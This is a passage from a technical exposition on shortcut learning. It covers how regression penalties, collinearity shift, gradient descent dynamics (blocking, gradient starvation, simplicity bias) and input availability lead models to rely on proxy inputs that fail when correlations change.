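His formula covers unstable estimates and assumes that the regression includes the right inputs. He also describes a failure closer to example A. A regression may give weight to an irrelevant input because that input stands in for something the model omits, and the forecasts go wrong when the input starts to behave differently. Once economists re-estimate the model with data from after the change, the input loses its weight and the model fits well again, so a good fit after re-estimation doesn't show that the old model was sound.

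Models that rely on causes can also fail when the causes change. In another of Hendry's examples, the exchange rate determines national output until a certain date, and then a different variable does. A regression on both variables over the whole period divides the weight between them. If the switch came halfway through 100 periods, the regression would still give the exchange rate about a quarter of its old effect. Later movements in the exchange rate could then badly bias the forecasts, whereas repeating the last observed output would be right on average.

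### Why validation favours the wrong weights

Held-out data from the same source as the training data have nearly the same S, so a validation score measures the excess error only under the old correlations. In example A, choosing by validation error would favor the model with both inputs (0.0095) over the model with x₁ alone (0.2), even though the model with both inputs does worse after the break. It would also rule out a ridge penalty of 0.1, which raises the validation error to 0.023 but would lower the error after the break from 1.84 to 1.12.

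Validation can also fail to separate good weights from bad ones. If the label in example B again has noise with a variance of 1, the expected validation error is 1.0064 for the ridge weights and 1 for the true weights. It would take about 2,500 test examples for the gap between the two errors to reach twice its standard error, but only about 50 if the inputs were uncorrelated in the test data.

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse how the ridge penalty affects reliance on a proxy. They divide each example into a core part, which determines the label apart from noise, and a spurious part, which is only correlated with the core part. In a photograph of a boat on blue water, the boat is the core part and the background the spurious part. To measure reliance, they replace the core part with one drawn independently, such as a truck, and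 keep the background. They compute the covariance, C, between the model's new output and the original label. If the model ignores the background, C is zero.

For a linear model, C is the sum of each spurious input's weight times its covariance with the label. In example B, this is 0.43 × 0.99, or about 0.43. When outputs and labels both have mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error on the recombined examples is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), so if C is 0.6, the error is at least 0.4.

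Without a penalty, C averages zero over the label noise, which agrees with the earlier result that least squares is unbiased. The proof assumes that the model receives the core part exactly. In example A, the model receives a noisy version, and C is 0.95 even without a penalty.

With a penalty, C depends on three further things:

- **The effective penalty.** When examples are scarce relative to inputs, a penalty acts as if it were larger. With two examples per input and uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, a penalty of 0.1 acts like one of about 0.17.
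- **What the core part leaves unexplained.** The upper limit that Bombari and Mondelli derive for C rises as the core part predicts the spurious part more closely.
- **The simplicity of the spurious part.** The limit also rises when the spurious part has a large variance in some direction. A uniform background is simple in this sense, because its pixels vary together.

The last point was tested on 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. Processing the backgrounds to spread the variance more evenly lowered C but raised the error on ordinary test images. The background had been helping the model to predict, and would keep helping as long as boats appeared on blue water.

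As the penalty rises from zero, the test error under training conditions first falls, because the weights become more stable, and later rises. C starts at zero, rises, and goes back to zero when the penalty is so large that the model's output almost vanishes. Bombari and Mondelli also prove that C is still rising at the penalty with the lowest test error. The proof requires normally distributed inputs, core inputs that are uncorrelated with one another and have equal variance, and enough examples per input.

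Example B shows the same order of events. With unlimited data, the proxy's weight rises from 0 to a peak of 0.43 as the penalty increases to about 0.14, then declines. With 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, the lowest expected test error comes at a penalty of about 0.002, far below the penalty at which the weight peaks. A developer who tunes the penalty by validation therefore accepts some reliance on the proxy, whose weight here averages 0.08 instead of 0.

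In the same example, the tuned penalty still lowers the total error after a break. The expected excess error on uncorrelated inputs falls from 0.10 to 0.08, because steadier weights reduce the error by more than the bias towards the proxy increases it. C measures the bias but not the instability of the weights. When data are plentiful or the core input is noisy, instability matters less and C is a better guide to the error after a break.

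A model trained without a penalty can still have the bias. Bombari and Mondelli also study *random features* models, which are very wide networks with a fixed, random hidden layer, where training adjusts only the output weights. They prove that such a network makes almost the same predictions as a ridge regression with a positive penalty, even when the network's own penalty is zero. The size of this equivalent ridge penalty depends on the function that each hidden unit applies. In their experiment, it was about 0.05 with the common tanh function, and C was clearly above zero. With a nearly linear function, it was about 0.005, and C was close to zero.

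### A simulation with changed correlations

Ecologists often fit a model in one region or period and apply it to another, so they routinely encounter changed correlations. In *Collinearity: a review of methods to deal with it*, Dormann, Elith and colleagues (2013) give the example of plant growth that depends only on rainfall, in a place where warmer sites are also drier. A regression may give some weight to temperature. If the climate then warms while rainfall stays the same, the model wrongly predicts a change in growth.

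Correlations between inputs can change over time. In weather records from four American cities, the correlation between daily temperature and precipitation varied by about 0.2 over the decades and sometimes changed sign. The correlation between temperature and the dryness of the air stayed near 0.8 and varied by only about 0.1. Dormann and colleagues attribute this to a direct causal link between the two.

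One study compared ways of handling collinearity on 4,000 simulated training sets, each with 1,000 cases and 21 inputs. Twenty of the inputs formed four groups of five, with correlations only inside each group, and the last was independent. The label followed one of five rules, from a single linear term to a mixture of squares and interactions, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The study simulated each rule at eight levels of collinearity, with 100 training sets for each combination.

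They then applied 23 methods, including stepwise regression, ridge, the lasso, methods that merge correlated inputs into new variables, and machine-learning methods such as random forests, which average many decision trees. They tested each model on five data sets. One had the same correlations as the training data, one had somewhat stronger correlations, and one had somewhat weaker correlations. In the fourth, the inputs became less correlated only at high values, and in the fifth, the inputs were independent.

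Most methods did very well when the correlations stayed the same, and slightly stronger or weaker correlations made little difference. In the last two test sets, where the correlations changed a lot, errors rose substantially and varied much more from one data set to another, especially after training on highly collinear data. Dormann and colleagues call this "a dramatic loss of prediction accuracy". Methods designed for collinearity were generally no more reliable. Several that merge correlated inputs did well under the old correlations but badly under the new ones, which suggests that they had never identified the right inputs.

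One model's predictions stayed near-perfect in every test set. The researchers had supplied it with the correct inputs and the correct form of the rule, so only the weights remained to be estimated. Hendry's formula implies this result for a correct model with 1,000 cases and few weights. Most of the extra error in the other models must therefore have come from uncertainty about which inputs mattered, or in what form.

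Among methods without that knowledge, three held up best when strong collinearity disappeared completely: ridge regression, MARS (a flexible regression method), and keeping only the best single predictor from any set of inputs correlated above 0.7. Dormann and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation favoured the last method, because in four of the five rules no group contained more than one input that affected the label. Keeping one input per group is much riskier when several of them affect the label.

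Ridge did well in the study even though it caused the problem in example B. The study had noisy labels and many candidate terms, so a penalty could remove a lot of instability. The study's version of ridge also included some of the lasso's penalty. In example B the label contains no noise, so the penalty can only do harm.

### Collinearity shift in species distribution models

Later work measured the effect with real species. A *species distribution model* uses climate and other conditions at the places where people have recorded a species to predict where it can live. In *Collinearity in ecological niche modeling*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2019) studied Maxent, the most widely used program for this purpose, on 22 North American carnivores and nine Australian marsupials. They divided each species' records into four parts, either at random or by region, then trained models on three parts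 and tested them on the fourth. Each model used up to four climate variables from a set of 19. For every model, they calculated the *collinearity shift*, the average absolute difference between the correlations among its variables in the training areas and those in the test areas.

Testing in a different region lowered the average AUC from about 0.69 to 0.64. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a recorded location above a random one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The share of known locations that the models correctly identified fell from about 90% to 82%. The models performed worse when the collinearity shift was larger and when the climate was unlike those in training, but the strength of the correlations in the training data had no detectable effect. The separate effect of the shift was modest, with an increase of one standard deviation associated with a loss of about 0.01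 in AUC and three percentage points in correctly identified locations.

Choosing only inputs with correlations below 0.7 made no difference, whether or not the test region was new. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because Maxent already penalises surplus inputs, and because a strong correlation is not necessarily more likely to change than a weak one. The same rule succeeded in the simulation by Dormann and colleagues, but there the strong correlations were the ones that disappeared, so the rule may not help when other correlations change.

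Chen, Liang and Feng simulated correlation shifts of different sizes in *Quantifying uncertainties of ecological forecasting under climate change* (revised 2023). They trained linear models and random forests on 1,000 cases with three inputs, then varied the correlation between two of them across 19 values from −0.9 to 0.9. They report that prediction errors doubled when the correlation changed by more than 0.9, and that errors were larger when the training inputs had been highly correlated. Random forests generally did worse than linear models, which had the advantage of the correct inputs and functional form.

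The doubling of the error probably overstates the practical harm to the linear models. By Hendry's formula, the root mean squared error of the study's simplest linear model, noise included, could rise only from 0.50 to about 0.51, even with the most collinear training data. An error that doubles must therefore exclude the noise and start very small. Inputs outside their training range did more damage in this study than changed correlations did, and climate change is likely to bring both at once.

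A good fit to present conditions is also a poor guide to performance over time. *Days of Future Passed* (2026), a study of tick distributions, found that Maxent performed relatively poorly across decades despite its reputation for fitting well. The study attributes the unstable projections to small changes in how the climate variables relate to one another. This explanation is an interpretation, since other things also changed between the decades.

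Ecologists can look for a collinearity shift before they have any new records of a species, because S depends only on the inputs. *Disentangling interpolation…* gives a method for mapping the places where the correlations among a model's inputs differ from those in its training data, whatever algorithm produced the model. The map shows where errors could grow, but how much they grow also depends on d, which can differ greatly between two models with the same validation score.

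## How gradient descent stops learning an input once another explains the label

The weights in the last two sections came from solving equations. Neural networks are too complicated for that, so developers train them by *gradient descent*, which starts from small weights and changes them in many steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The order in which the network learns to use its inputs then matters, because an input can end up with too little weight if another input explains the label first, even when solving the equations would give both the right weights.

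### Learning from the remaining error

For a linear model with squared error, gradient descent follows the *delta rule*. After each example, every weight changes by

change in wᵢ = η × (label − prediction) × xᵢ,

where η is the step size. The difference in brackets is the remaining error, and it is the same for all the weights. Suppose that two inputs and the label all equal 1. If the first input already has a weight of 1, the prediction is correct and the error is zero, so the second weight does not move, however well the second input would predict the label alone. If both weights start at zero, they rise together and stop at 0.5 each.

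Over a whole training set, the average change in a weight is the step size η times the covariance of its input with the remaining error. Learning stops when the error no longer correlates with any input, which is also the condition that defines the least-squares weights. The delta rule therefore converges to the least-squares weights if it runs for long enough with a small enough step, but this can take a very long time.

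According to *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* (Sutton and Barto, 1987), Widrow and Hoff first described the rule as a way to train neural networks. Psychologists later arrived at the same rule separately, to explain how animals learn.

### Blocking in rats

*Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967) reports the experiment that prompted the psychologists' version. Hungry rats learned to press a bar for food. Kamin then gave them a three-minute signal (a light, a noise or both) that ended in a brief electric shock. Rats that have learned to expect the shock press the bar less during the signal. To measure this, Kamin divided the presses during the signal by the total presses during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the signal had no effect, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing during the signal.

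| Training, always followed by shock | Median ratio when tested with the light alone |
|---|---|
| Light and noise together, 8 times | 0.05 |
| Noise 16 times, then light and noise together 8 times | 0.45 |
| Noise 24 times, never the light | 0.44 |

The first two groups saw the light paired with the shock equally often, but the second group learned almost nothing about the light. This effect is called *blocking*. Kamin suggested that the light was "redundant" for these rats because the noise already predicted the shock.

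The rats must have noticed the light, because in 153 rats trained on the noise, the median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15 when Kamin first added it. A more sensitive test showed that they learned a little about the light on that first trial, but nothing measurable on the next seven. Blocking largely disappeared when Kamin raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes as he added the light (ratio 0.14), but not when he used a strong shock throughout (0.36). He concluded that the rats learned only when the shock surprised them.

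Rescorla and Wagner turned this idea into an equation. As Sharp (2024), in *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, explains, older theories compared the shock with what each signal predicted separately. Rescorla and Wagner compared it with the combined prediction of all the signals present:

ΔV = β(λ − ΣVᵢ).

Here V is the strength of one signal's association with the shock, β is a learning rate, λ is the strength the shock can support, and ΣVᵢ is the total for all signals. This is the delta rule with inputs of 1 for signals that are present and 0 for the others.

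With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, the noise reaches a strength of 0.97 after 16 trials on its own. This leaves an error of 0.03, and the light can gain only about half of it. Without the earlier noise trials, the light and the noise would each reach about 0.49 after eight trials together. A larger shock raises λ and creates a new error, so the light can gain strength again.

Models usually receive all their inputs from the start, so a related effect, *overshadowing*, is a closer parallel. Kamin trained rats on the light and a quiet noise together, without first training them on either alone. After eight trials, the ratio was 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise. He proposed that the rats learned about the light faster, and that the light then blocked learning about the noise. In support of this, overshadowing disappeared when he used a 4-milliampere shock, which made rats learn either signal within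 a few trials. The delta rule gives a similar result when inputs differ in size. An input one-fifth as large as another ends up with one-fifth of the other's weight, so it contributes one twenty-fifth as much to the prediction.

Blocking may be less dependable than Kamin's results suggest. Maes and colleagues reported 15 failures to replicate it. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, attributes these failures to their choice of signals, repeated test trials and reliance on a single control procedure. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, point out that the equation cannot explain why animals learn more slowly about a signal they have often met without any consequence. These disputes concern animals and do not affect the arithmetic of the delta rule, which still holds for linear models.

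### Two inputs with a correlation of 0.99

In Kamin's experiment, the light and the noise always occurred together once he had combined them, so nothing could separate them. Real inputs usually differ a little. Example B, without its ridge penalty, shows how slowly gradient descent uses such a difference. The label equals x₁, the proxy x₂ correlates with x₁ at 0.99, and both inputs have variance 1. Both weights start at zero, the step size is 0.5, and each step uses the whole training set. The changes at each step are then

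change in w₁ = 0.5 × (1 − w₁ − 0.99w₂)
change in w₂ = 0.5 × (0.99 − 0.99w₁ − w₂).

The first step brings the core input's weight to 0.5 and the proxy's to 0.495. The proxy gains almost as much because the whole label is still unexplained and the proxy correlates with the label almost as strongly as the core input does.

Adding the two equations gives a rule for the sum of the weights, and subtracting them gives a rule for the difference. The correct sum and difference are both 1. Each step multiplies the sum's distance from 1 by 1 − 0.5 × 1.99 = 0.005, and the difference's distance from 1 by 1 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.995. After 20 steps, the sum is correct to many decimal places, but the difference is only 1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.095, so the weights are about 0.55 and 0.45.

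| Steps | w₁ (core) | w₂ (proxy) | Error in training | Error if the inputs become uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.0050 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.0041 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.0018 | 0.18 |
| 460 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

The first step removes 99.5% of the training error. Nearly all the later steps separate the core input from the proxy, which hardly affects the training error but determines how well the model performs after the redundancy breaks. A larger step size does not help much, because above about 1.005 the sum overshoots by more with each step and the weights grow without limit.

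### Early stopping acts like a penalty

Developers often use *early stopping*, which ends training when the error on held-out data stops improving. Stopping after t steps of size η has roughly the same effect as a ridge penalty of 1/(ηt). In the example, stopping after 20 steps corresponds to a penalty of 0.1. Early stopping keeps 9.5% of the difference between the weights, and the penalty keeps 9.1%. A model trained for a short time can therefore have the faults of a penalised model even without a penalty.

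As with ridge regression, some of this is worthwhile when labels are noisy. With label noise of variance 1 and 1,000 training examples, the expected validation error is lowest after about 360 steps, when the proxy's weight averages 0.08, the same as with the best ridge penalty. But the expected validation error falls only from about 1.005 after 20 steps to 1.002 after 360. On a small validation set, random variation could easily hide this improvement, so a developer might stop much too early. With 100,000 examples, the best stopping point moves to about 1,240 steps, so more data corrects the weights only if training also lasts longer.

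### One strong input and ten weak ones

The two inputs in example B are about equally strong, so at first they share the weight. A much stronger input can receive nearly all of it. In the linear version of the eleven-input data at α = 1, the eleventh input has ten times the covariance with the label of any other input, so its weight initially grows ten times as fast. With a step size of 0.1, the weights after 20 steps are about 0.90 on the eleventh input and 0.10 on each of the others, while the true weights are 0 on the eleventh and 1 on each of the others. Removing 90% of the remaining error in the weights would take more than 6,000 further steps.

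Charles Sutton and colleagues designed these data to imitate the dirt road, with the ten weak inputs as the road edges and the strong one as the ditch. The label depends on the sum of the ten, so the best classifier gives them equal weights. They trained the logistic regression with a penalty on large weights and averaged each result over 100 random data sets of 1,000 cases each. At high α, removing the strong input made the model much less accurate.

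Small weights alone would not have caused this loss, because a yes-or-no answer depends only on whether the weighted sum is above or below zero. Ten equal weights of 0.1 give the same answers as ten equal weights of 1. The ten weights must have become unequal or taken the wrong sign, or the model's constant term must have outweighed them. This probably happened because 1,000 cases leave random errors in the weights, and these errors matter more when the weights are small.

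The experiment shows weight undertraining but not that gradient descent causes it. Logistic regression with a penalty has a single best set of weights, which any training method reaches if run to completion. Without a penalty and with enough data, the best weights would be the correct ones. The penalty also favours the strong input more as α rises, because α sets the scale of the input as well as its redundancy. At α = 10, a weight of 0.1 on the strong input can replace weights of 1 on all the others, which reduces the sum of squared weights from 10 to 0.01.

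### Gradient starvation

Classification networks usually minimise the *cross-entropy loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. For two classes, the error signal from an example is 1 minus that probability. When the network's score for the correct class rises from 0 to 5, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.993 and the signal falls from 0.5 to 0.007. If one strong input produced that score, every other input in that example receives a signal about 75 times weaker than at the start.

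Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect *gradient starvation*. They analysed a network with one hidden layer and two inputs that occur only in the first class. One input is present in every example of that class, and the other in only a fraction, f, of them. Training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. They prove that an example containing only the rarer input then gets a probability of at most

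1 / (1 + e^(−f ln((1 − δ)/δ))).

If the rarer input is present in 10% of the examples, this limit is 72% when training continues to a probability of 99.99%, and 61% when it stops at 99%. Both limits are low for an input that perfectly predicts the class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues conclude that the network cannot classify an example with only the rarer input, but this overstates their result. The probability in their model always stays above 50%, so the answer is still correct. The low probability matters when the two inputs indicate different classes, because the common input has at least ten times as much influence.

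They also tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs, making all the dog pictures brighter and all the cat pictures darker. A standard network reached 100% accuracy on new pictures with the same change, but only 43.2% on unaltered ones. The network had apparently learned little besides brightness, even though shapes and whiskers were still visible in the training pictures.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) gives a more general analysis using a *linearised* network, an approximation to a very wide network in which the output is a linear function of the weights. A *feature* here is a pattern in the network's responses to the training examples, and its strength depends on how much the responses vary along that pattern. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the network's response to the second at the end of training.

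Whether features affect each other's learning depends on the loss. With squared error, a linearised network learns each feature independently and at its own rate, as with the sum and the difference in the worked example. The difference was slow to learn only because it varied so little. With cross-entropy, the error signal from an example is a nonlinear function of the network's total score for it. Features that occur in the same examples therefore affect each other's learning, and a strong feature can hold back a weaker one.

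The proof covers two classes and two features that overlap slightly in the same examples. It assumes a linearised network with a penalty on squared weights, and it relies on an approximation of the training equations. Under these conditions, strengthening the stronger feature always lowers the final response to the weaker one. This result applies to the end of training, so longer training would not undo it.

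The evidence for ordinary networks is experimental. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift in the points, a straight line could just separate the classes, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate, even though its boundary now ran very close to the points. Longer training, several common forms of regularisation and a different optimizer did not change this.

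Two of their tests used images:

- **Coloured digits.** The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training examples, depending on the set, but in only 10% of the test examples. A standard network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test, while a network trained on grey images scored 73.0% in the test.
- **Hair colour.** A network learned to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. Its average accuracy was 94.6%, but it was right about blond men only 40.4% of the time.

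The coloured digits are weaker evidence for starvation than they seem. The experimenters deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits, so shape could predict at most 75% of the labels, while colour predicted about 85%. Even an ideal learner would follow colour when the two disagreed, for the same reason that least squares relied on the proxy in example A. The hair test has less of this problem because the hair is visible in the photographs, but the small number of blond men may alone explain part of the failure.

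Pezeshki and colleagues note that starvation can also be useful, because ignoring weaker features may protect the network from overfitting if the strongest feature keeps its relation to the label.

### Geometric and statistical skews

A model may use a proxy because the core input is noisy. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why classifiers also use a proxy when the core input predicts every label correctly and the proxy does not. They studied deliberately easy tasks, in which the model receives the two inputs separately, the proxy has only two values, and the proxy is independent of the core input within each class, and found two causes.

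The first, *geometric skew*, affects the *max-margin* classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 for the correct class. A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy approaches it over time if the classes can be separated and some further conditions hold.

Suppose most cows in the training data stand on grass and most camels on sand, and that grass counts as 1 and sand as −1. The least typical cow on grass has a value of 1 on the core input, and the least typical cow on sand has a value of 2. The camels mirror the cows. A weight of 1 on the core input alone gives every cow a score of at least 1, with a sum of squared weights of 1. Weights of 2/3 on the core input and 1/3 on the background achieve the same minimum score, but their squares add up to only 5/9. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the background, even though the core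 input alone separates the classes. If the least typical cow on sand also had a core value of 1, the background would get no weight.

Larger groups tend to contain more unusual examples, so the majority is likely to include the harder cases. In tests on standard images of digits and objects, Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier needed larger weights as the number of training examples grew. They do not prove that this always happens, but they derive how it would affect the proxy's weight. Let r be the size of the core weights needed to classify the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the proxy equals 1 or −1, its weight is at least 1 − 2√r and at most 1/r − 1. When r is below 1/16, the proxy's weight exceeds 0.5, and reversing the proxy is enough to make the classifier get a majority example wrong if that example's score was 1. When r is close to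 1, the proxy gets almost no weight.

The second cause, *statistical skew*, appears when training stops after a finite time. Suppose the core input equals the label, which is 1 or −1, and the proxy matches the label in 90% of examples. The max-margin classifier gives the proxy no weight. But at the start of gradient descent, every example has the same error, so the matching examples have more total effect than the mismatched ones, and the proxy gains weight. By the time the mismatched examples' larger errors make up for their smaller number, all the errors are small and the weights change very slowly.

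With the exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy, the proxy's weight settles at ½ ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.1. Its relative influence declines only because the core input's weight keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of training time t (the number of steps multiplied by the step size). The core input's weight reaches ten times the proxy's at a t of about 100,000, and twenty times at about 6 billion. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that a similarly slow decline, in proportion to 1/ln t, occurs in all their easy tasks without geometric skew. The decline is slower when the proxy matches the label more often.

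In this small example, reversing the proxy would cause no mistakes, because the core input always has the larger weight. Mistakes appear when the proxy takes larger values than in training, or in tasks where some examples have weak core values.

To isolate statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one with a proxy that matched the label and one with a proxy that did not. They repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. Repeating an image adds no new data points, so it creates no geometric skew. The networks trained on the unbalanced set were nevertheless more vulnerable to changes in the proxy, both on digits and on photographs of objects.

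They also prove that linear classifiers do not rely on the proxy in these tasks when neither skew is present. A correlation between a proxy and the label therefore does not cause the failure by itself.

### Experiments from 2026

The network experiments above date from 2018 to 2020 and mostly used proxies that the researchers had added. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern without an added proxy, in images of tissue samples, fabrics, terrain and other subjects where fine texture matters more than shape. They divided the images into frequency components, ranging from low ones that describe gradual changes such as shading to high ones that describe fine detail.

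Networks trained on the complete images relied mostly on a few of the lowest components. When the researchers removed those components from both the training and test images and retrained the networks, accuracy rose by up to 10% on ordinary test images and by up to 40% under changed conditions, such as artificial fog. The remaining detail was also in the complete images, but the networks used it better when the easier information was absent. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday objects, the gain was only 0.6%.

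Gradient starvation would explain these gains, but Şirin and colleagues did not measure the error signals during training. Removing the shading may also have made the images more alike and so easier to learn from. Their results do suggest that relying on a shortcut can do harm even under training conditions, since ordinary test accuracy was lower too. A developer would have discovered the loss in accuracy only by training a second network without the low components.

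A network can also fail to learn a useful input when no redundant input competes with it. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) trained small networks on artificial data with many inputs that were irrelevant to the label. Accuracy on the hardest cases was about 50%, no better than chance, with all 20 optimizer settings they tried. When they kept the irrelevant inputs but froze the first-layer weights attached to them, accuracy on those cases rose to 68–71% with the three main optimizers. Masking the irrelevant inputs after normal training did not help, so the damage had occurred during training, as it does in gradient starvation. But these inputs did not predict the label, so they cannot have explained it first. The network may instead have fitted chance patterns in them.

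The optimizer made a difference in another of their tasks, where one of three patterns occurred in only 10% of examples. Accuracy on the rare pattern was about 56% with two common optimizers and 68% with a newer one, Muon. When the researchers held the weights on background inputs constant, all three reached between 84% and 89%. Muon's advantage therefore depended on whether the network could change those weights during training.

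The last task combined irrelevant inputs with misleading ones. Retraining the network without any of them still left accuracy on the hardest cases near chance, which suggests that the correct rule was too difficult for the network to learn even without competition. Masking the ditch would have allowed the same check on ALVINN.

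## Which of several redundant inputs a neural network relies on

Gradient starvation describes how a strong input limits how much a network learns from a weaker one, but it doesn't explain which inputs will be strong. In a linear model, an input's strength comes from its variance and its correlation with the label. A neural network first has to extract attributes such as colour or shape from raw data, and some are much easier to extract than others. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure this ease, and the measures sometimes give different predictions about which input a network will rely on.

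### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, drew ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, with 100 images of each combination. From these 100,000 images they selected training sets of 4,900 in which two attributes always went together. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange. Either of the two attributes alone predicted the label perfectly, and the third was irrelevant. They trained two standard image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on these sets.

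To see what a network had learned, the researchers froze it and trained a linear classifier to read each attribute from the activity in its upper layers. The images for this step combined the attributes at random, so the classifier could not infer the shape from the colour. Each attribute had seven possible values, so a random guess would be right 14.3% of the time.

When colour and shape both predicted the label, the classifier could read colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. When shape and texture both predicted it, the classifier could read shape better than texture. In some layers, the less readable attribute was even harder to read than in an untrained network, so training had removed some of the information about an attribute that predicted every label correctly.

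The networks preferred colour, then shape, then texture, which was also the order of how easily the classifier could read these features from the untrained networks. This order doesn't always hold, since Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on ordinary photographs relied more on texture than on shape. The artificial textures were fine patterns on simple shapes, which may have made shape unusually easy to extract.

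A network can represent an attribute without relying on it, so Hermann and Lampinen also measured reliance directly, in a task without images. Each example was a string of 32 binary digits. Half the string contained an easy input that a single linear layer could extract. The other half contained a hard one, which depended on whether two particular digits differed. The hard input matched the label in 90% of the examples, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. At test time, they made one input uninformative and measured how well the network did with the other.

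The network relied more on the easy input even when that input matched the label in only 80% of the examples. When the two inputs disagreed, an ideal classifier would have followed the hard one and been right 69% of the time. However, the network was trained on only 256 examples, and more might have changed which input it relied on.

### The simplicity of the decision boundary

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined simplicity precisely for artificial data, by counting the straight pieces in the simplest decision boundary that classifies as accurately as possible from one input alone. An input needs only one threshold if its low values all belong to one class and its high values to the other, but it needs four if the classes alternate in five bands.

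In one experiment, each of 50 inputs predicted the label perfectly. For one input, a single threshold separated the labels. For each of the other 49, the labels alternated across five bands of values. To test how much a trained network relied on an input, the researchers shuffled that input's values among the examples. Shuffling the simple input reduced accuracy to chance, but shuffling all 49 banded inputs together changed neither the network's answers nor its confidence in them. The result was the same with 249 banded inputs. When the researchers removed the simple input, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the banded inputs and reached 100% accuracy, so the earlier networks had enough capacity and data to learn them.

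The delta rule suggests why a network relies on a simple input rather than a three-band one. Suppose the three-band input is 0 for one class, and −1 or 1 equally often for the other. Its average is 0 in both classes, so it has no covariance with the label, and its weight gets no consistent push at the start of training. Every example pushes the weight on the simple input in the same direction. Shah and colleagues prove that, in a network with one hidden layer, the weights on the simple input are much larger after a few steps than those on the three-band input, which have barely moved. By then the network makes almost no errors, so little remains to drive further learning.

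But a lack of covariance with the label can't fully explain why networks ignore some inputs. In another data set, one input had five bands and the rest had seven. The networks relied only on the five-band input, although none of the inputs covaries with the label if the bands are symmetrical.

The networks relied on a simple input even when it was less predictive than the others. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple input so that it could predict at most 95% of the labels, and combined it with seven-band inputs that predicted all of them. The networks scored about 95% on new data and did not use the banded inputs. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they had probably memorised many of the remaining training examples instead of learning the bands.

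The researchers found the same preference in images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with a zero always paired with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard networks relied only on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Networks may not always ignore the photograph completely, however. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports networks that do use it in this task. That finding comes from treating a network's top-ranked components as its most important features.

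Boundary pieces are hard to count in real images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) object in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work lacked a general definition of a feature. They give one and prove the bias for networks with one hidden layer. Paren (2026) lists other definitions of simplicity in *Sometimes less is more*, including varying slowly across the input, needing few parameters, and being easy to extract from an untrained network. He expects most of them to agree outside specially constructed data.

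### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of an input. *Predictivity* is how often the input, used alone, gives the correct label. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract and use the input. High availability can make a network rely on an input more than its predictivity justifies.

Availability can't explain why a model relies on an input if we infer availability from that same reliance. The researchers therefore changed physical properties of the inputs that they expected to affect availability. They increased an input's values to make it more available, or passed it through several random nonlinear transformations to make it less available.

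In their artificial data, the core input predicted the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut predicted it equally well or less well. Within each class, the two inputs had a correlation of 0.6. Some reliance on the shortcut is correct in such data. For example, when the shortcut predicts the label 85% of the time, the best classifier gives it about 0.4 times the weight of the core input. The researchers defined *shortcut bias* as reliance beyond that of the best classifier.

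When the two inputs were equally predictive, the networks preferred the amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers and was much smaller in networks without nonlinear units. That agrees with the earlier results for linear models trained to completion without a penalty.

Hermann and colleagues also derive how the two properties trade off in a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and leave positive sums unchanged. The network is more sensitive to the input with the larger value of a × μ, where a is the input's amplification and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations. Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to μ values of 1.28 and 1.04, so amplifying the less predictive input by a factor of 1.24 is enough to make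 the network more sensitive to it. The result gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and it relies on an approximation and on the examples in each class being very similar.

Making an object larger in an image acts like amplifying it. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. A standard network, ResNet-18, relied more on the larger shape, and it relied on a sufficiently large circle even when the square was more predictive.

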